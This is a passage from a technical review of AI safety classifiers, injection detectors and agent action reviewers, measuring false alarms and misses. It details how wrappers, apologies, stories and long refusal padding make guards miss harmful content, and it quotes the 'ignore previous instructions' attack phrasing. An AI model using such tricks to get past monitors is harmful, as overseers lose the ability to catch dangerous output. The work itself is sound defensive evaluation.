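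She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless questions from benchmarks that collect dangerous-sounding ones. About 14% of verdicts flipped, but only a third of these flipped to the wrong verdict, so the false-positive rate fell. The passages therefore pushed verdicts toward "safe" whether or not the query was harmful, as padding did for most guards in SafetyNIAH. Guards rarely flag ordinary questions, so there would be fewer false alarms to remove on those.

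Adding one passage caused most of the flips, and going from one to ten added few. She and her colleagues conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause of the instability. That fits SafetyNIAH, where dilution had already begun at 256 words. But the direction of the flips changed with length in two guards. With one passage, 55% of Llama Guard 4's flips were misses, and with ten passages 95% were. For Llama Guard 3, the share rose from 50% to 75%. A little extra text seems to have flipped these two guards' verdicts in both directions, and more of it pushed them toward "safe".

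The passages' relevance mattered less. Random passages caused fewer flips than relevant ones in three of the five guards and more in the other two. A different search method lowered the flip rates but did not change the overall pattern.

The team also tested the guards on 54,179 replies from eight language models. Each guard judged the same reply twice, once after the question alone and once after the question with its passages, and 8.4% of verdicts flipped. The replies had no safety labels, so the researchers read 150 of the flips and found that 64% replaced a right verdict with a wrong one. They present these errors as missed harm, but the direction of the flips is less clear than for queries. In a larger sample of 200 flips, which included replies to harmless questions, 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe". The counts imply that at least 20 of the 200 were new false alarms.

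An unsafe prompt can make a guard model label a safe reply unsafe. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and had guard models classify the reply. The share of replies labelled unsafe was higher with the unsafe prompt by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. It barely changed for ShieldGemma (Google's guard model) and NemoGuard (Nvidia's). Both use a separate template for judging replies, so the design of the template can prevent this error.

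Instructions helped less with retrieved passages. When She and colleagues told the guards to ignore the passages, flips became rarer for all five guards when they judged replies, but for only three when they judged queries. For four of the five, a larger share of the flips on queries were now errors. More reasoning lowered gpt-oss-120b's flip rate by only about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 points on replies. In about a fifth of cases, the smaller gpt-oss-20b ran out of tokens before it reached a verdict.

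### Stock phrases and judges that compare two answers

Some safety judges compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the safer one or declare a tie. Researchers use them to rank language models. These judges have no threshold, so their errors can't be expressed as recall or a false-positive rate.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 such judges from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families, all released in 2024 or earlier. They changed answers in five ways that should not affect safety:

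- **Apology:** a fixed sentence at the start that apologises and declines, followed by the complete original answer.
- **Citation:** a claim of authority at the start and an invented source at the end.
- **Extra length:** a longer rewording with the same meaning.
- **Closing offer:** a polite offer of further help at the end.
- **Order:** the same two answers in the opposite order.

In one test, the judge compared an answer with an altered copy of itself, so the right verdict was always a tie. The score is the share of comparisons the altered copy won minus the share it lost. In the other, more realistic test, the judge compared answers from two models, and the score is the change in a model's win rate after its answers were altered. For order, a positive score means a preference for whichever answer came first. The table gives the median of the 11 judges, with the range in brackets.

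| Change | Answer against its own copy | Answers from two models |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | +48 points (−49 to +97) | +6 points (−8 to +15) |
| Citation | −7 (−48 to +2) | −5 (−8 to 0) |
| Extra length | −5 (−25 to +8) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| Closing offer | 0 (−17 to +10) | 0 (−1 to +2) |
| Order | 0 (−36 to +64) | −4 (−29 to +18) |

Nine of the 11 judges strongly preferred the copy with an apology, although it kept all of the original content. Apologies often accompany refusals, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suspect that judges have learned to associate them with safety. When the altered sentence is the only difference between two answers, even a slight preference can decide every comparison. The effect is much smaller in the second test, probably because the two models' answers differ in other ways that matter more.

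In the realistic test, extra length only slightly hurt the longer answer. Because the meaning stayed the same, this is a useful check on the effect of length. But the answers were ordinary chatbot replies, far shorter than an agent transcript, and a judge that compares two long answers may still call both safe.

When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran the same comparisons without any changes, up to 5.7% of the judges' individual votes changed, though win rates moved by at most 0.6 points. The typical shifts from apologies and citations are well above that level, while those from extra length are close to it. Taking the majority vote of three judges with opposing biases reduced the effects, but did not eliminate those of apologies and order.

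### Restyled answers and classifiers that score one

Adding an apology might help an answer win a comparison but still leave it on the unsafe side of a threshold. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers that label one answer at a time. They had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers, each as a story, a news report or a list of bullet points. Human annotators then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time.

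Another experiment left the original answers intact and added several paragraphs of stock refusal text, after the answer or on both sides of it. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each classifier missed. HarmBench is a benchmark of harmful requests with its own classifier, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model.

| Classifier | Original | Story | Bullet points | Refusal text after | Refusal text on both sides |
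|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 14% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 48% | 28% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 2% | 8% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 2% | 100% | 100% |

Stories raised the miss rate of the HarmBench classifier by 24 percentage points, which is 12 answers out of 50. In three of the classifiers, stories caused more misses and lowered the false alarm rate by 6 to 8 points, as a general drop in scores would. Llama Guard 3 moved slightly in the opposite direction. Bullet points raised the accuracy of all four classifiers, but only by one or two answers in 100.

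The story effect may be due to dilution as well as style. In the one example that Eiras and colleagues print, the story is more than twice as long as the answer it replaces, and much of the added text is scenery, so the harmful content makes up a smaller share of the text.

The refusal text, unlike the stories, is boilerplate. It led WildGuard to label every answer safe. Adding it after the answer nearly halved ShieldGemma's misses, but adding it on both sides raised them to 90%. Dilution alone would not cause these opposite effects, since both versions added benign text.

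Lengthening the refusal text after the answer also raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate, which reached 94% when Eiras and colleagues extended that text to at least 8,000 characters. They did not try neutral text of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the refusals and how much from the length. They designed the text as an attack, and an ordinary application would seldom produce a harmful answer followed by pages of refusal.

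### Fixed sentences and repeat-test noise

A rewrite can slightly change a reply's meaning, and a verdict can change by chance. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) controlled for both in *Style Over Substance*. They added fixed text before or after 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from a public jailbreak benchmark, leaving the replies themselves unchanged. Six of these wrappers made harmful replies sound responsible, and three made refusals sound dangerous. To measure each judge's noise level, they also gave most judges the same unwrapped reply three times and recorded how often the verdicts disagreed.

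The next table shows the highest flip rate that any wrapper produced, counting only replies that the judge had labelled correctly without it.

| Judge | Noise | Harmful reply newly missed | Refusal newly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | 0.5% | 19.9% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only prompt | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 12.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
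| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Only GPT-4o-mini with the general prompt and Llama Guard 4 clearly moved beyond their own noise. The worst wrapper for GPT-4o-mini was a token refusal in front of the harmful reply, and the worst for Llama Guard 4 was a claim of an educational purpose. For DeepSeek and gpt-oss-safeguard, every flip rate was below the noise level. The other judges exceeded theirs in a few cases, but none of those increases in errors remained significant after Zhou and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. (They measured Llama Guard 4's noise on wrapped replies, because they could not run the repeat test on the originals.)

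Taking the majority of three repeated judgements did not help much, lowering GPT-4o-mini's worst flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Instructing it to ignore tone and grade only the content cut the rate to 1.7%. The general prompt already included a warning that a refusal followed by harmful detail is unsafe, so small differences in the instructions can matter a lot.

The two most effective wrappers arguably change more than style, because each adds a claim about what the reply is or why it exists. Wrappers that add only commentary, such as a disclaimer, had an average flip rate of 2.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% for Llama Guard 4. Some commentary made judges stricter. Adding a moralising sentence at the end led Llama Guard 4 to flag 16 harmful replies it had previously missed, and it missed no new ones.

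Dangerous-sounding text around a refusal rarely caused a false alarm in any of these language models. By contrast, a simple keyword rule flagged 100% of the refusals it had previously passed when one particular sentence was placed before them. The retrieval study reports no repeat test, but the noise levels suggest that a flip rate of 3% could be largely noise, while Llama Guard 4's 24% almost certainly isn't.

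### Trigger words in harmless sentences

Injection detectors often raise false alarms over single words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore". In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set called NotInject to measure this. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in one of harmless inputs, and kept words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and then three people with security expertise removed words that had little to do with injection. GPT-4o-mini used the remaining 113 words to write 339 harmless sentences, a third each with one, two and three trigger words. The researchers checked the sentences by hand.

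Every input in NotInject is benign, so a detector's error rate on it is a false-positive rate. Li and Liu also measured false positives on ordinary benign inputs and recall on attacks:

| Detector | FPR, ordinary inputs | FPR, NotInject | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's PromptGuard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset's detector | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
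| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |

Comparing the first two columns is more informative than reading the NotInject column alone. PromptGuard flagged almost every sentence in NotInject, but it also flagged most ordinary inputs, so trigger words explain only part of its failure. ProtectAI v2 gives clearer evidence of the effect of trigger words, because its flag rate was three times as high on NotInject as on ordinary inputs. Llama Guard 3 passed nearly everything, including most attacks.

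InjecGuard is Li and Liu's detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa later known as PIGuard. To find its trigger words, they fed it every token in its vocabulary one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences from the flagged tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the model from scratch. Its false-positive rate on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and recall rose slightly.

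Lek and colleagues ran newer guard models on NotInject and counted false alarms by the number of trigger words. IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of sentences with one trigger, 5.3% with two and 10.6% with three. Qwen3Guard's rates were 0%, 0.9% and 3.5%. WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 both reached 2.7% at three triggers. ShieldGemma raised no false alarms, and nor did Lek and colleagues' own model, LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the whole text instead of predicting a label directly.

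The rise from one to three triggers suggests that these cues add up, which would matter for long inputs because they tend to contain more such words. But the numbers are small, with Granite Guardian's increase being from 2 sentences to 12, and each level uses different sentences, which may also differ in length or subject. The low rates don't show that injection detectors have improved, because most of these guards detect harmful content in general.

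### Phrasing that resembles an attack

Whole sentence patterns can also act as triggers. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same collections. A simple classifier that only counts words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, so the task may not require recognizing harm.

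To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers used GPT-4o to replace the harmful parts of each request with harmless ones while keeping the grammar the same. For example, a question about how to make a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned requests correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned requests to remove the original sentence patterns, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

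Wang and colleagues describe the low scores on cleaned requests as a collapse in performance, and on benign text all of the errors are false alarms. The recovery after rephrasing is weaker evidence than it seems, because a probe that flags only familiar patterns would fail to flag any rephrased request, harmful or not. The researchers did not rephrase the harmful originals for comparison. Another of their tests suggests that probes do miss unfamiliar harmful requests, since those trained on one collection caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two others.

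Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness is inherent to probing, since different layers and types of classifier gave similar results. But they trained all of these probes on harmful and harmless requests from separate collections with different phrasing. They did not try adding matched benign examples to the training data, which greatly reduced false alarms for Kale and Vishwanath. When Wang and colleagues asked the underlying language models directly whether a request was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time, so the models could make the distinction that the probes missed.

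### From sentences to records and logs

None of these experiments tested a classifier on harmless JSON records or server logs. Trigger words could cause more false alarms there than in NotInject, where full sentences usually make the harmless sense of a word clear. A log line about a kill signal gives a classifier much less context. But content that looks like code may be harder to disguise with prose. Zhou and colleagues found that the most effective wrappers for GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4 caused no flips on replies about malware and hacking, though for GPT-4o-mini that category had only 17 replies.

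Training data can teach a classifier to associate format with risk. Li and Liu had few attacks in formats such as CSV files in their training data, so they generated 435 more in 17 formats, including JSON, HTML, tables and log files. These made up less than 1% of the training data. Before the retraining with harmless trigger sentences, adding these attacks raised recall from 70.2% to 76.0% and lowered the false-positive rate on ordinary inputs from 21.5% to 18.6%. But the false-positive rate on NotInject rose from 24.8% to 35.7%.

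This increase shows that a small number of one-sided examples can noticeably change a detector's false alarms on quite different text. It doesn't show that the detector had come to treat JSON or logs as suspicious, because NotInject consists of sentences. The detector may still have learned to use format as a shortcut, since Li and Liu added no matching harmless records in the 17 formats. The harmless sentences they added later covered the trigger words but not the formats, and they did not measure false alarms on harmless text in each format.

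## False alarms on the tool outputs of AI agents

In one of AgentDojo's simulated banking tasks, a user asks an agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a record whose only field, "message", contains "Password updated." PIGuard scored this confirmation 1.00. If the operator's software discards every tool output that PIGuard flags, the task fails even though nobody has attacked the agent.

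Liu ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors on 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, including this record. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs, while Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged fewer than 1%. False alarms on machine-written records are therefore common with some detectors but not inevitable.

### Replaying the correct tool calls

AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, both include the sequence of tool calls that solves each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model or any attack in the data and recorded what the tools returned. The outputs are benign by construction, so no annotator had to judge them. This produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 outputs from 675 τ-bench tasks.

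AgentDojo writes its records in YAML, a format that puts a field name, or key, before each value. τ-bench uses JSON. For comparison, Liu collected 7,504 passages of general text, each 80 to 220 words long. About a third came from business emails, a third from educational web pages and a third from READMEs, the introductory pages of software projects.

Measuring recall also required outputs that contained attacks. Liu placed AgentDojo's attacks wherever an outsider could write to the simulated data, such as the description of a calendar event, and repeated the same calls. τ-bench has no attacks, so Liu took 62 from the InjecAgent benchmark and added them to product names, which sellers write in an online marketplace.

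Searching each output for the text of the attack proved an unreliable way to label the attacked outputs. AgentDojo breaks long text over several lines when it writes YAML, so the search missed every output that carried one of the attack templates and labelled it benign. A detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have seemed to raise false alarms. Liu instead compared each output with the one that the same call had returned from the clean data, and labelled it as injected if the two differed. Any evaluation that relies on text search could overstate false-positive rates in the same way.

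### False alarms on general text and on records

The table shows the share of harmless text that eight of the detectors flagged at their default thresholds. Prismor is a small generative model, and Sheltron is a small encoder that also takes a label for the source of the text. Sheltron and Horizon-Labs were trained on inputs that resemble an agent's.

| Detector | FPR, general text | FPR, AgentDojo (YAML) | FPR, τ-bench (JSON) |
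|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 4.8% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

ProtectAI v2 shows the sharpest contrast, flagging 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails but two-thirds of τ-bench's records. Most of its few false alarms on general text were on READMEs, which are full of links, badges and HTML tables. PIGuard's false alarms on general text were also mostly on READMEs. It flagged 24.6% of them, and its overall rate of 9.4% implies an average of about 1.8% on emails and web pages.

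Records do not raise every detector's scores. Nine of the fifteen detectors flagged a smaller share of AgentDojo's outputs than of general text, and twelve flagged a smaller share of τ-bench's. Qualifire Sentinel flagged almost a fifth of general text and almost no tool outputs. An operator who tested only on prose would have rejected Sentinel for false alarms that would rarely occur in the agent's use, and might have accepted ProtectAI v2.

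Testing detectors on one agent is a better guide to their ranking on another agent than to their false-positive rates there. Liu ranked the detectors by false-positive rate on each benchmark and compared the rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The coefficient was 0.67, so about five in six pairs of detectors came out in the same order, ignoring ties. The rates were much less stable. Prompt Guard 1's fell from 31.9% to 4.8%, while Prismor's rose sevenfold. The benchmarks differ in their tools and subjects as well as in format, so these changes don't show whether JSON or YAML causes more false alarms.

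A detector's false alarm rate can vary widely with the subject of the application. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) wrote harmless prompts for six kinds of assistant, using trigger words from NotInject. ProtectAI v2 flagged 27% of the prompts for a Python assistant and 82% of those for a travel assistant. These were user prompts rather than tool outputs.

Their results for InjecGuard, the earlier name of PIGuard, are more doubtful. It reportedly flagged at least 98% of harmless prompts in five of the six applications and missed at least 98% of the attacks in the same five. Swapping its two labels would make it an almost perfect detector in those applications. Kholkar and Ahuja also report that a detector from fmops flagged nothing, whereas Liu left it out of the comparison because it flagged every README passage and even a remark about nice weather. An error in handling labels would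 explain both oddities.

Some false alarms on retrieved text are easier to understand. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a 5.7% false-positive rate for a set of combined defences on benign retrieved text, and attributes most of the false positives to passages that resemble instructions, such as documentation of system commands. The tool outputs that Liu's detectors wrongly flagged, such as a password confirmation, contain no instructions. A detector should therefore be able to clear them without working out whom the text addresses, as it must for a software manual.

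### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

Tasks have about 3.5 tool outputs each in AgentDojo and about 2.3 in τ-bench, and a single false alarm blocks the task. The table shows the share of tasks that false alarms would block if errors were independent, calculated with the formula already used for chunks, and the share that Liu measured.

| Detector and benchmark | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, if independent | Tasks blocked, measured |
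|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2, AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Sheltron, AgentDojo | 10.6% | 32.4% | 28.9% |
| ProtectAI v2, τ-bench | 66.9% | 91.9% | 80.3% |
| Prismor, τ-bench | 46.2% | 75.5% | 67.7% |
| PIGuard, τ-bench | 11.0% | 23.3% | 20.9% |

The 71% estimate for ProtectAI v2 on AgentDojo assumes that every task has the average number of outputs. In practice the number varies, and extra outputs add little to the risk of a task that is already likely to fail, so independent errors would give a figure somewhat below 71%. The close match therefore doesn't prove that the classifier's errors are independent.

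Comparing the two detectors avoids this problem. On the same AgentDojo tasks, ProtectAI v2 flagged 102 outputs and PIGuard flagged 100, but ProtectAI v2 blocked 67 tasks and PIGuard only 58. PIGuard's false alarms evidently cluster more within tasks, perhaps because of repeated templates. ProtectAI v2's alarms also cluster on τ-bench, where it flagged two-thirds of all outputs but raised no false alarms in about a fifth of the tasks.

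When false alarms are rare, clustering does little to reduce the share of tasks affected. An older ProtectAI model, v1, flagged only 12 of AgentDojo's 339 outputs (3.5%), but each came from a different task, so 12.4% of tasks had a false alarm. A real agent would probably trigger more false alarms per task than these figures suggest, because Liu replayed only the calls needed to solve each task. An agent that looks in the wrong folder or repeats a search produces more outputs that the detector could wrongly flag.

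### Removing keys and markup

Liu changed how the detectors received the text to see how much of the problem comes from format. One change stripped the markup from READMEs. Another removed the YAML keys from AgentDojo's outputs, so that PIGuard received only the values. For Sheltron, Liu labeled the source of the text as a tool result instead of "other". READMEs have no entry in the final column because they contained no attacks.

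| Detector and text | Change | FPR, default threshold | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, READMEs | Markup removed | 24.6% → 5.6% | |
| ProtectAI v2, READMEs | Markup removed | 9.8% → 4.2% | |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | Keys removed | 20.0% → 6.7% | 2.1% → 3.0% |
| Sheltron, AgentDojo | Source declared | 28.6% → 10.6% | 30.3% → 20.1% |
| Sheltron, τ-bench | Source declared | 85.6% → 4.4% | 92.3% → 95.2% |

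Removing the keys cut PIGuard's false alarms by two-thirds, while its recall at the default threshold rose only slightly, from 73.1% to 74.3%. The keys had therefore inflated the scores of many harmless outputs without helping PIGuard detect attacks. Some of the effect could still come from length, since removing keys or markup also shortens the text.

Length can't explain Sheltron's result, because only the source label changed and the text stayed the same. This is the cleanest of the three comparisons, although the label is part of Sheltron's own input format, not boilerplate in a document. An operator who leaves the label at "other" would see false alarms on most of τ-bench's records and might mistakenly attribute them to the JSON.

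Giving a classifier more information can also make it perform worse. Sheltron's encoder accepts the user's request as a separate segment, though its documentation does not describe this use. When Liu included the request, the false-positive rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. On AgentDojo, AUROC improved from 0.86 to 0.91, but recall at 1% FPR fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. Including the request improved Sheltron's ranking of outputs overall but worsened it among the highest scores.

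Liu does not report the length of the tool outputs or break down the results by length. The password confirmation is only a few words long, so padding cannot explain its score of 1.00. The study is therefore much better evidence about format than about length. It offers little evidence about records of thousands of tokens, which most of the detectors would have truncated.

### Why fewer false alarms did not mean better detection

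Removing the keys cut PIGuard's false-positive rate by two-thirds but raised its recall at 1% FPR by less than one percentage point. Many scores fell below 0.5, but a few harmless outputs still scored higher than almost every attack, and those outputs determine the threshold for 1% FPR.

A 1% limit allows five false alarms on the 585 benign outputs, but these can probably involve only one distinct output. Liu obtained the 585, along with 432 injected outputs, by replaying the 339 calls under each of three attack templates, which gives 195 benign and 144 injected outputs per template. The attacks did not reach the 195 benign outputs, so their text is presumably the same in all three replays, and flagging two of them would already exceed 1%. This would also explain why recall is so uncertain for Llama 3.1, one of the prompted judges Liu tested. Its estimated recall is 55.3%, with a 95% interval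 from 26.6% to 75.2%, and Liu attributes the width to a few benign outputs with high scores.

Raising the threshold fixed Sheltron's false alarms on τ-bench, but no threshold gives PIGuard both few false alarms and useful recall on AgentDojo. With its source label set to "other", Sheltron flagged 85.6% of harmless outputs at the default threshold. When Liu raised the threshold to allow only 1% false positives, it still caught 92.3% of attacks. The wrong label had raised nearly all the scores but mostly preserved their order, so a higher threshold could still separate most attacks from harmless outputs.

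The same counts show a weakness in the recall figures at the default threshold. PIGuard flagged 100 of the 339 clean outputs, but only 39 of those were among the 195 outputs that attacks could not reach. The other 61 must be among the 144 outputs with space for an attacker's text, which PIGuard flagged before any attack was inserted.

| Detector | Clean outputs that attacks cannot reach | Clean outputs that attacks can reach | The same outputs with an attack |
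|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 20% | 42% | 73% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 20% | 44% | 59% |

ProtectAI v2 flagged 44% of the clean tool outputs and 59% of the attacked versions, a difference of only 15 percentage points. Much of its apparent recall therefore comes from outputs it would have flagged without the attack. The recall test doesn't show this because it compares attacked outputs with benign outputs of other kinds. A fairer test would also include the clean versions of the attacked outputs, as Kale and Vishwanath did.

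The outputs that attackers can reach include emails, web pages and event descriptions. These may well be longer than a confirmation message, which could explain their higher false alarm rate. They also contain more prose in other people's voices, which could explain it too, and the published results don't separate the two explanations.

### Rankings that do not transfer

Operators often choose a detector by its recall on a public benchmark. Liu tested this practice by adding BIPIA, which inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions. All figures below are recall at a 1% false positive rate on the same benchmark.

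| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompted judge (Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters) | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

PIGuard, the best detector on BIPIA, ranked thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. Kendall's coefficient was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. With only fifteen detectors, a coefficient of 0.28 is compatible with no relationship or with a moderate one. But the reversals for individual detectors such as PIGuard are far too large to dismiss as noise.

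Besides format, the attacks' goals and wording help explain the reversals. All of AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent take a consequential action, such as sending money, while BIPIA also includes attacks that ask for an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of the harmless-task attacks, the next best detector caught 39%, and every other approach caught at most 20%. Prismor, which was trained on ordinary prompt injections, caught most of AgentDojo's attacks, which openly address the model with phrases about ignoring previous instructions. It missed most of the InjecAgent attacks hidden in product names, which are less explicit.

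### What the training data explains

PIGuard's training data is public, so Liu could search it for text from the benchmarks. The data contains 1,116 labelled BIPIA inputs, with the surrounding emails, tables or code, and 65 of the 75 text attacks from BIPIA's training half. None of the attacks from the test half appear, and recall on that half alone is still 95.1%, so PIGuard did not simply memorize the attacks. But it was trained on the same kinds of document, with attacks inserted in the same way, so the score is weak evidence of how well it detects attacks in other kinds of input.

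PIGuard's training data includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts with a median length of 178 characters rather than inside tool outputs. When the attacks appeared in τ-bench's product records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of the outputs with any other InjecAgent attack. Training on an attack did not improve detection when the attack was inside a record. Only nine attacks were absent from the training data, so the comparison could miss a modest benefit, but a large one seems unlikely.

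Horizon-Labs' training data supports the same conclusion. It includes five public datasets that contain attacks planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched them for exact copies of text from AgentDojo's attack templates, BIPIA's attacks and InjecAgent's attacks and found none, though the search could have missed paraphrases. The detector still had the highest recall on both agent benchmarks.

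Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. The evidence supports this better for recall than for false alarms. Sheltron's makers also trained it on agent data, but it flagged 10.6% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. Both versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost none, though its documentation mentions no agent data. The harmless records in a detector's training data probably matter as much as the attacks, but most makers publish too little to check this.

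Some detectors raise false alarms because of what an agent does rather than how a record looks. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for attacks that plant false entries in an agent's memory. Its false-positive rate was first measured on poisoned sessions in which a defence had prevented the data theft. On benign sessions, it flagged every agent that recalled something from memory before sending an email. An agent that looks up a deadline and emails it to colleagues performs the same operations in the same order as one that leaks a secret. Only the recipient differs, and the detector ignored recipients by design. Its false-positive rate therefore depended on whether the model behind the agent tended to consult memory before sending, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models did.

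### False alarms in deployed coding agents

Few false-alarm figures from working agents are public, and the best ones concern classifiers that judge an agent's actions rather than the tool outputs it receives. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that approves or blocks commands in place of the user. A quick first check gives a yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. If the answer is to block, the model examines the same input again with written reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first check had a false-positive rate of 8.5%, and the two checks together had a rate of 0.4%.

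The second look raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases, and from 1.8% to 5.7% in 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. The set of real cases is small, so its percentages are rough.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checked actions if errors were independent. Anthropic acknowledges that this would be a serious problem if each false alarm ended the session. Instead, the agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for another way to proceed. The system stops the agent only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. A separate probe screens tool outputs for injections, and the agent still receives flagged outputs, along with a warning. A false alarm on a password confirmation would therefore be a nuisance, but it would not remove information the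 agent needs.

Anthropic also removes tool outputs and the agent's own messages from the action classifier's input, leaving the user's messages and the tool calls. It does this mainly to keep injected text and the agent's excuses away from the classifier. When Anthropic tried keeping this text in, the classifier did worse on the set of overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to judge and gives the agent less opportunity to influence the verdict. This is a rare example of a working system in which removing surrounding text helped, but the result does not separate the effect of length from that of persuasion, and it concerns the recognition of dangerous actions rather than false alarms.

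OpenAI took a different approach with Auto-review, which decides whether its coding agent Codex may act outside a restricted environment. According to OpenAI's documentation, Auto-review receives a compact transcript that usually includes relevant tool outputs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that in a sample of internal sessions it approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is roughly an upper limit on the false-positive rate, because users sometimes approve actions they should have refused, so some of Auto-review's refusals may have been correct.

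In an illustrative snapshot from the same company, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review, and the reviewer refused 7. The agent found a safer path in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the proportions depend on the kind of work and the configuration. The 0.9% is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because the two systems send different actions for review.

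Such a reviewer can also change its behaviour when its maker edits the prompt. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a blog post, quotes a release note of July 13, 2026, in which OpenAI announces that it returned a deployed reviewer to its previous review policy and request format after "a prompting regression". The quoted note does not list the errors the new prompt caused, but a false-positive rate measured before such a change may not hold after it.

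A false alarm does more harm when it leads to a loss of access than when it only triggers a retry. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, suspicious cybersecurity activity above certain thresholds can lead to a temporary loss of access to some models. If a customer does not give each user a separate identifier, its entire organisation can lose access.

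## Toxicity and moderation scores on long documents

Researchers ran toxicity scorers on long text years before agents needed injection detectors. They most often used Perspective, which Jigsaw built for readers' comments. In 2023, two researchers at Cambridge found that Perspective processed only the first 501 characters of any text. Many published toxicity figures for web pages and other long documents may therefore reflect only the openings of those documents.

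### From readers' comments to training data

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) traces how the use of Perspective spread. Jigsaw launched it in 2017, and at its peak it processed 500 million requests a day. It was free and fast, and users didn't have to prepare the text first. Of 223 papers that used it, 83 tested it as a detector of toxic language or hate speech, and 50 used it to measure online discussion. The other 90 applied it to language models, 29 to filter training data and 61 for evaluation.

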